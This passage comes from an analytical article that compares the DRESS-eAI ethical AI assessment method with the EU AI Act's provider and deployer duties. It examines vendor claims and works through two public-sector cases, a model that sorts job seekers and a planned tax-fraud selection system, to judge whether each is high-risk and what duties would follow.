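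For the recruitment tool, the provider might first decide that the rate of wrongly rejected candidates may differ by at most two percentage points between women and men, and then measure the difference. A "yes" to the scan question shows that someone has run a fairness test, but not which measure they used, whether they had set a limit or whether the tool passed.

Conformity assessment also requires separate work. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces the three checks for providers that assess their own systems. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets them, and confirms that development and monitoring match the documentation. Risk scenarios and lists of owners from DRESS-eAI could go into the provider's risk management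 file, but they would not replace test results or a description of the system's design and training data.

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires the provider to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after launch, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The need for a new assessment therefore depends on what has changed, and a company that repeats its scan every January could miss a modification made in March.

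The same problem affects monitoring after sale. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. They must write a monitoring plan. The Commission has to publish guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties apply. The sixth phase of DRESS-eAI relies mainly on another survey and on feedback from staff. A survey can show that nobody is responsible for monitoring, but it cannot detect a rise in the error rate that nobody has measured.

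### What deployers need

Article 9 does not bind an organisation that only uses a high-risk system, and the deployer duties in Article 26 are narrower. The text published by the European Commission leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources for human oversight. A bank can fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. Felländer expected extensive reporting and auditing in finance, among other sectors, but a well-run bank may have little to add for this duty.

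A deployer that carries out all six phases of DRESS-eAI therefore does much more than Article 26 requires. It may have good reasons to do so, such as avoiding discrimination claims or protecting its reputation, but a vendor should not tell it that the Act requires all six phases.

The fundamental rights impact assessment is a closer match. An organisation that has finished the first four phases of DRESS-eAI should have most of the material for it. The European Commission's *Article 27* also requires the deployer to describe its human oversight and complaint arrangements, and to notify the market surveillance authority of the results using a template from the AI Office.

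Even this duty does not require continuous assessment. It applies to the first use of a system, and the deployer must update the information if it finds that something has changed. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. Regular reviews are still useful because a deployer that never checks the system again is unlikely to notice a change.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal analysis of public-sector deployers' duties, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum. It concludes that national authorities may examine effects on rights more rigorously before a system goes into use, whereas the duties on providers are fully harmonised across the EU. If this reading is right, a broad method like Felländer's has the best prospects in the public sector.

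### Limits the authors acknowledge

Felländer and colleagues write that DRESS-eAI does not inherently provide a full compliance assessment for laws such as the AI Act, then still a proposal. It also does not directly measure algorithmic bias, which would require analysing the training data and the system's performance. They describe it as a playbook for people who work together, without specific checklists or guidelines.

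They also admit that the questionnaire depends on self-reporting. Staff may misunderstand a question or give the answer they think management wants. Repeated surveys can create a closed loop in which the results seem to confirm that the method works. For example, a department that has learned which answers count as good could improve its second result without improving the system. The authors recommend having the answers independently reviewed or asking several people each question. Asking several people would catch honest mistakes, but would help less if they all had the same reason to look prepared.

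The authors also concede that an organisation may lack the money, technical resources or expertise for work across departments, and that the method is most realistic for those with at least basic experience of AI. This is a problem for Felländer's wider argument, because the least prepared organisations are probably also the least able to use her remedy. The authors refer organisations with limited resources to a free digital version, but it does not support all of the stakeholder phase, in which affected people can comment.

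The evidence that the method works comes from two cases the authors evaluated themselves: a system that classifies job seekers and one that looks for tax fraud. All five authors disclose an affiliation with anch.AI on the first page, four of them alongside a university, but declare that they have no competing interests. A company that sells assessments benefits from a paper that finds its method effective, and many readers would expect the declaration to mention this. The authors have not released the data, citing the participating organisations' privacy rights, so outsiders cannot check the results.

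### What the later platforms claim to add

anch.AI turned the method into a software platform in 2022. AI4Europe's *anch.AI*, a company profile, mentions a "5-step methodology", although the paper has six phases, and almost 200 screened uses of AI. It calls the company an "independent validator". That title has no legal status under the Act, which leaves mandatory outside assessments to notified bodies. The profile also advertises an "AI Act Governance Sandbox" for trying out projects and sharing knowledge, which is different from the regulatory sandboxes that public authorities supervise. In the slides *Innovation humans can trust*, anch.AI offers product teams "validation" that their AI complies with the Act.

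Asenion claims to do more. Its platform adds Fairly AI's automated testing agents to the framework. According to Populer's *Asenion (formerly Fairly AI + anch.AI)*, a repost of the company's own profile, the platform covers systems that make predictions, generate content or carry out tasks on their own. In its launch release, reposted by Benhamou Global Ventures, Asenion promises "end-to-end AI Act compliance".

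Automated tests could fill the largest gap in DRESS-eAI. Software can compare error rates between groups every time a model changes, so nobody has to rely on an engineer answering "yes". The provider must still decide how large a difference is acceptable and remains legally responsible for the declaration of conformity.

The platform may well have developed beyond the method in the 2022 paper, but the paper's two cases are evidence only for that earlier method. The AI4Europe profile cites no outside evaluation. In a convincing evaluation, two teams would scan the same system separately and compare their results with measured error rates. A year later, the evaluators could check whether the risks the teams ranked highest were the ones that caused problems.

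## Two public-sector systems put through the assessment

Felländer and colleagues tried out DRESS-eAI on two systems. One sorted job seekers by their distance from the labour market, roughly how hard it would be for them to find work. The other, still an idea, would select online marketplace transactions to check for tax fraud. The authors name neither organisation, but their descriptions suggest a public employment service and a tax authority. The legal analysis depends on this reading because several duties apply only to public bodies. The Swedish Tax Agency took part in the workshops behind the method, but that doesn't show it was the organisation in the second case.

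### A model that sorted job seekers

The first system, which was in development, used a deep learning model to predict each job seeker's distance from the labour market. Fixed rules then used the prediction to place the person in one of three groups, and a case worker could change the group. The model used 64 features, drawn from personal data on hiring, education and language skills and from data on the state of the labour market. The personal data came from a self-assessment survey for new job seekers and from stored records for people the organisation already knew.

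An early worry was that the system would discriminate against groups such as foreign-born women. If employers had often turned these women down in the past, the model might place a foreign-born woman further from the labour market than an equally qualified man. Whether this hurts her depends on whether people in the group she is assigned to get more help or less. The paper doesn't report what happened to people in each group.

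The assessment found the system exposed to data bias and to bias of the creator, and found weaknesses in accountability and governance. The team identified nine risk scenarios that were both likely and severe, which the authors do not list, and gave each one countermeasures and an owner. The organisation then made three changes:

- It altered the interface so that case workers would be less likely to misuse the model's output.
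- It wrote statements of the system's purpose and communicated them to the people concerned.
- It introduced methods for explaining the output, and defined what it had to explain and to whom.

It also set up a permanent ethics group from several departments to support its developers, because nobody had been responsible for an ethical AI framework.

The three changes are real, but none would make a biased prediction less biased. The main worry was discrimination, yet the authors report no comparison of error rates between foreign-born women and other job seekers, before or after the changes. They write that the organisation still needed an approach to fairness for future systems. They describe no consultation with job seekers, although the method has a phase for it. They still conclude that the system "could then be scaled". If nobody had compared the error rates, scaling the system would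 have exposed more people to any remaining bias.

It is also unclear how much of this the method caused. The worry about discrimination came early, and there was no comparable project without the assessment, so the organisation might have made some of the changes anyway. The ethics group is the best evidence in the paper for Felländer's view that departments must work together. The authors also found that many risks came from poor collaboration with the business unit or unclear instructions to it, and added a "business owner" to the roles in their survey.

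### A planned search for tax fraud

The second system would monitor transactions on marketplace platforms and select some for review. It would run in the platforms' own IT environment and use information about the transaction and the individual.

Most of the findings concerned the organisation. It had no clear strategy for ethical AI, no systematic way to detect and handle ethical risks, and nobody accountable for them. It could not monitor AI systems. The assessment also showed that it needed a central steering committee and more staff competence. A year later it had a policy on ethical AI and a plan to set up a steering committee.

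That is modest progress for a year. The authors don't report whether the organisation had become able to monitor AI systems or had ever built this one. Still, an organisation that learns at the planning stage that it cannot monitor AI has time to fix the problem or drop the project before the system harms anyone.

The assessment also found a "large exposure" to data bias and bias of the creator, the same two pitfalls as in the first case. Since the system was only an idea, this finding probably reflects missing safeguards rather than measured errors. Two cases are too few to tell whether these weaknesses are common in public bodies or whether the questionnaire tends to produce this result.

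Felländer and colleagues say the cases demonstrate the method's "effectiveness and feasibility". The evidence for feasibility is decent because two organisations completed an assessment, one during development and one during planning, and acted on the results. The evidence for effectiveness is weak because the researchers evaluated their own method, do not explain why they chose these two cases, and report changes in policies and procedures but not any effects on job seekers or taxpayers.

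### Whether the job-seeker system is high-risk

The most detailed guidance on these questions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are expected to follow them. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, so some examples may change.

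Two entries in Annex III could cover the job-seeker system. Point 4(a) concerns "the recruitment or selection of natural persons". The European Commission gives a similar example, software that employment agencies use to match candidates with vacancies. It considers this high-risk because the software affects which candidates the agency refers to employers and which vacancies job seekers see. The job-seeker model predicts a person's distance from the labour market, and the paper mentions no vacancies. If the employment service referred only people in the nearest group to employers, point 4(a) would probably apply. If the groups only determined what support people received, it would fit poorly.

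Point 5(a) is more likely to apply. It covers systems that public authorities use to "evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits and services". The draft guidelines count "employment and training services" among these, and eligibility includes the level of service a person receives. A system that decides who gets a training place, or how much coaching, would therefore be covered. The guidelines exclude systems that merely recommend who should assess an application, so a system that only decides which office handles a case would not be covered.

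The exemption in Article 6(3) is unlikely to apply, because it does not cover systems that profile people. Predicting how far someone is from the labour market almost certainly counts as profiling, and Felländer and colleagues write that job seekers are "profiled using a deep learning model". A provider that claims the exemption must explain in writing why its system does not profile anyone (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026), which this provider would struggle to do.

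Two other possible defences for the employment service also fail under the draft guidelines. It can't rely on a case worker's ability to change the group, because the European Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a listed use. Nor can it argue that the model only produces a number and simple rules do the sorting, because a system split into parts is assessed as a whole if the parts together influence decisions about individuals.

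The system is therefore very probably high-risk under point 5(a), and possibly under point 4(a). It is unclear how the three groups were used. If they affected neither support nor referrals, the system could fall outside both points, but it would then have no obvious purpose.

### Whether the tax system is high-risk

The tax system is harder to classify. The relevant entry is point 6, on law enforcement, because checking for tax fraud is not a decision about public benefits. Point 6 covers systems used by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities, including those that profile people "in the course of the detection, investigation or prosecution of criminal offences".

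A tax authority can have both administrative and criminal tasks. Recital 59, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems intended for tax authorities' administrative proceedings from the law-enforcement category. The European Commission applies this to "compliance checks that are not punitive in nature". The system would not be high-risk under point 6 if officials used the selected transactions to find undeclared income and correct tax bills, but it could be if they used them to find suspects for a criminal investigation.

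In the paper, "tax fraud" suggests a crime, while selecting transactions for "review" suggests an ordinary administrative check. National labels don't settle the matter either, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law. The draft guidelines refer to case law in which courts consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. One of the judgments they cite, *Åkerberg Fransson* (2013), came from Sweden and concerned tax penalties. A check that can lead to a heavy tax surcharge might therefore count as criminal even though the authority calls it administrative. The guidelines also exclude administrative offences from point 6, but they do not classify tax surcharges as either criminal or administrative.

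If the purpose is criminal law enforcement, the next issue is profiling. Under the guidelines, a system that detects suspicious transaction patterns is not high-risk, even if the transactions can be linked to people, unless it also assesses personal characteristics. The planned system would use information about individuals, so it would probably be high-risk. At the planning stage, the authority could still choose to use only amounts, dates and frequencies. It should also check the Act's ban on predicting that a person will commit an offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. Using transaction data makes a breach less likely but doesn't rule it out.

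Under the guidelines, a private company acts on behalf of an authority if the authority delegates an activity to it or requests its support in specific cases, but not if the company acts voluntarily or to meet its own legal obligation. A marketplace that ran the software at the tax authority's request could therefore fall under point 6, while one that ran the same software to meet its own reporting duties would not.

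### What the employment service would owe

The authors do not say who built the job-seeker model. The new ethics group's job was to support developers, which suggests the organisation developed at least some AI itself. If it built this system for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer. If it bought the system, it would have only the deployer and public-body duties below. The table compares the main duties with what the authors report.

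| Role and duty | What the assessment contributed | What the authors do not report |
|---|---|---|
| Provider: risk management (Article 9) | Nine priority scenarios with measures and owners | Tests against limits set in advance; a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Provider: data governance (10) | A warning about data bias | An examination of the training data for bias |
| Provider: documentation and logging (11, 12) | A description of the system and its purpose | A full technical file; automatic logs |
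| Provider: design for human oversight (14) | An interface altered to prevent misuse | Evidence that case workers notice and correct mistakes |
| Provider: conformity assessment, declaration, CE mark and registration (43, 47–49) | Some material for the file | The procedure itself |
| Provider: monitoring and incident reports (72, 73) | A scan that staff can repeat | Continuous data on errors |
| Deployer: instructions and input data (26(1), 26(4)) | Clearer purpose statements | Checks that input data are relevant and representative |
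| Deployer: oversight, monitoring and logs (26(2), 26(5), 26(6)) | The altered interface | Training for case workers; routines for suspending the system and keeping logs |
| Deployer: informing the people concerned (26(11)) | Purpose statements and explanation methods | A notice to each job seeker |
| Public body: fundamental rights impact assessment (27) | Risk scenarios and measures | Complaint arrangements; notification of the authority |
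| Public body: registration of its use (26(8), 49) | None | Registration |

The organisation is not to blame for many of these gaps, because the Act was only a proposal in 2022. The assessment helped most where the law requires people to think ahead, assign responsibility and explain themselves, and least where it requires measurements.

Meeting the data requirement could still take a lot of work. The system used survey answers to describe new job seekers and stored records to describe the others. Someone who underrates their language skills in the survey might therefore be put in a different group from an otherwise identical person whose record shows a course certificate. To check for this, the provider would have to compare the model's accuracy for the two data sources, and then for women and men and for people born in Sweden and abroad.

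The rights assessment would be easier because the employment service already had its scenarios and countermeasures. The service would mainly have to add how it uses the system, who oversees the system and how a job seeker can complain.

If the employment service launched the system before December 2027, it would have until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changed significantly in between. Replacing the deep learning model would probably count as such a change, while rewording a screen would not. This gives an agency with a flawed older model a small incentive to leave it unchanged until 2030, although data protection and discrimination law apply in the meantime.

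### What the tax authority would owe

If the tax system were used only for administrative checks, the authority would have few duties under the Act beyond supporting AI literacy among its staff. It would still have to follow data protection law, which matters because the system monitors private sellers.

If the system were high-risk, the authority would have the same deployer duties as the employment service, including the rights assessment and registration, which Article 49 places in a non-public section of the EU database for law-enforcement systems. If the authority were also the provider, it would have the provider's duties too. Because the software would run on the platforms, the authority would need agreements that give it access to logs and performance data. A platform that used the system under its own authority could also be a deployer.

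If the authority launched the system after the high-risk duties began to apply, it would breach the monitoring duty because it could not monitor AI systems. The assessment found this gap years before the duty applied, but the policy and planned committee that followed would not close it until someone also set up the monitoring.
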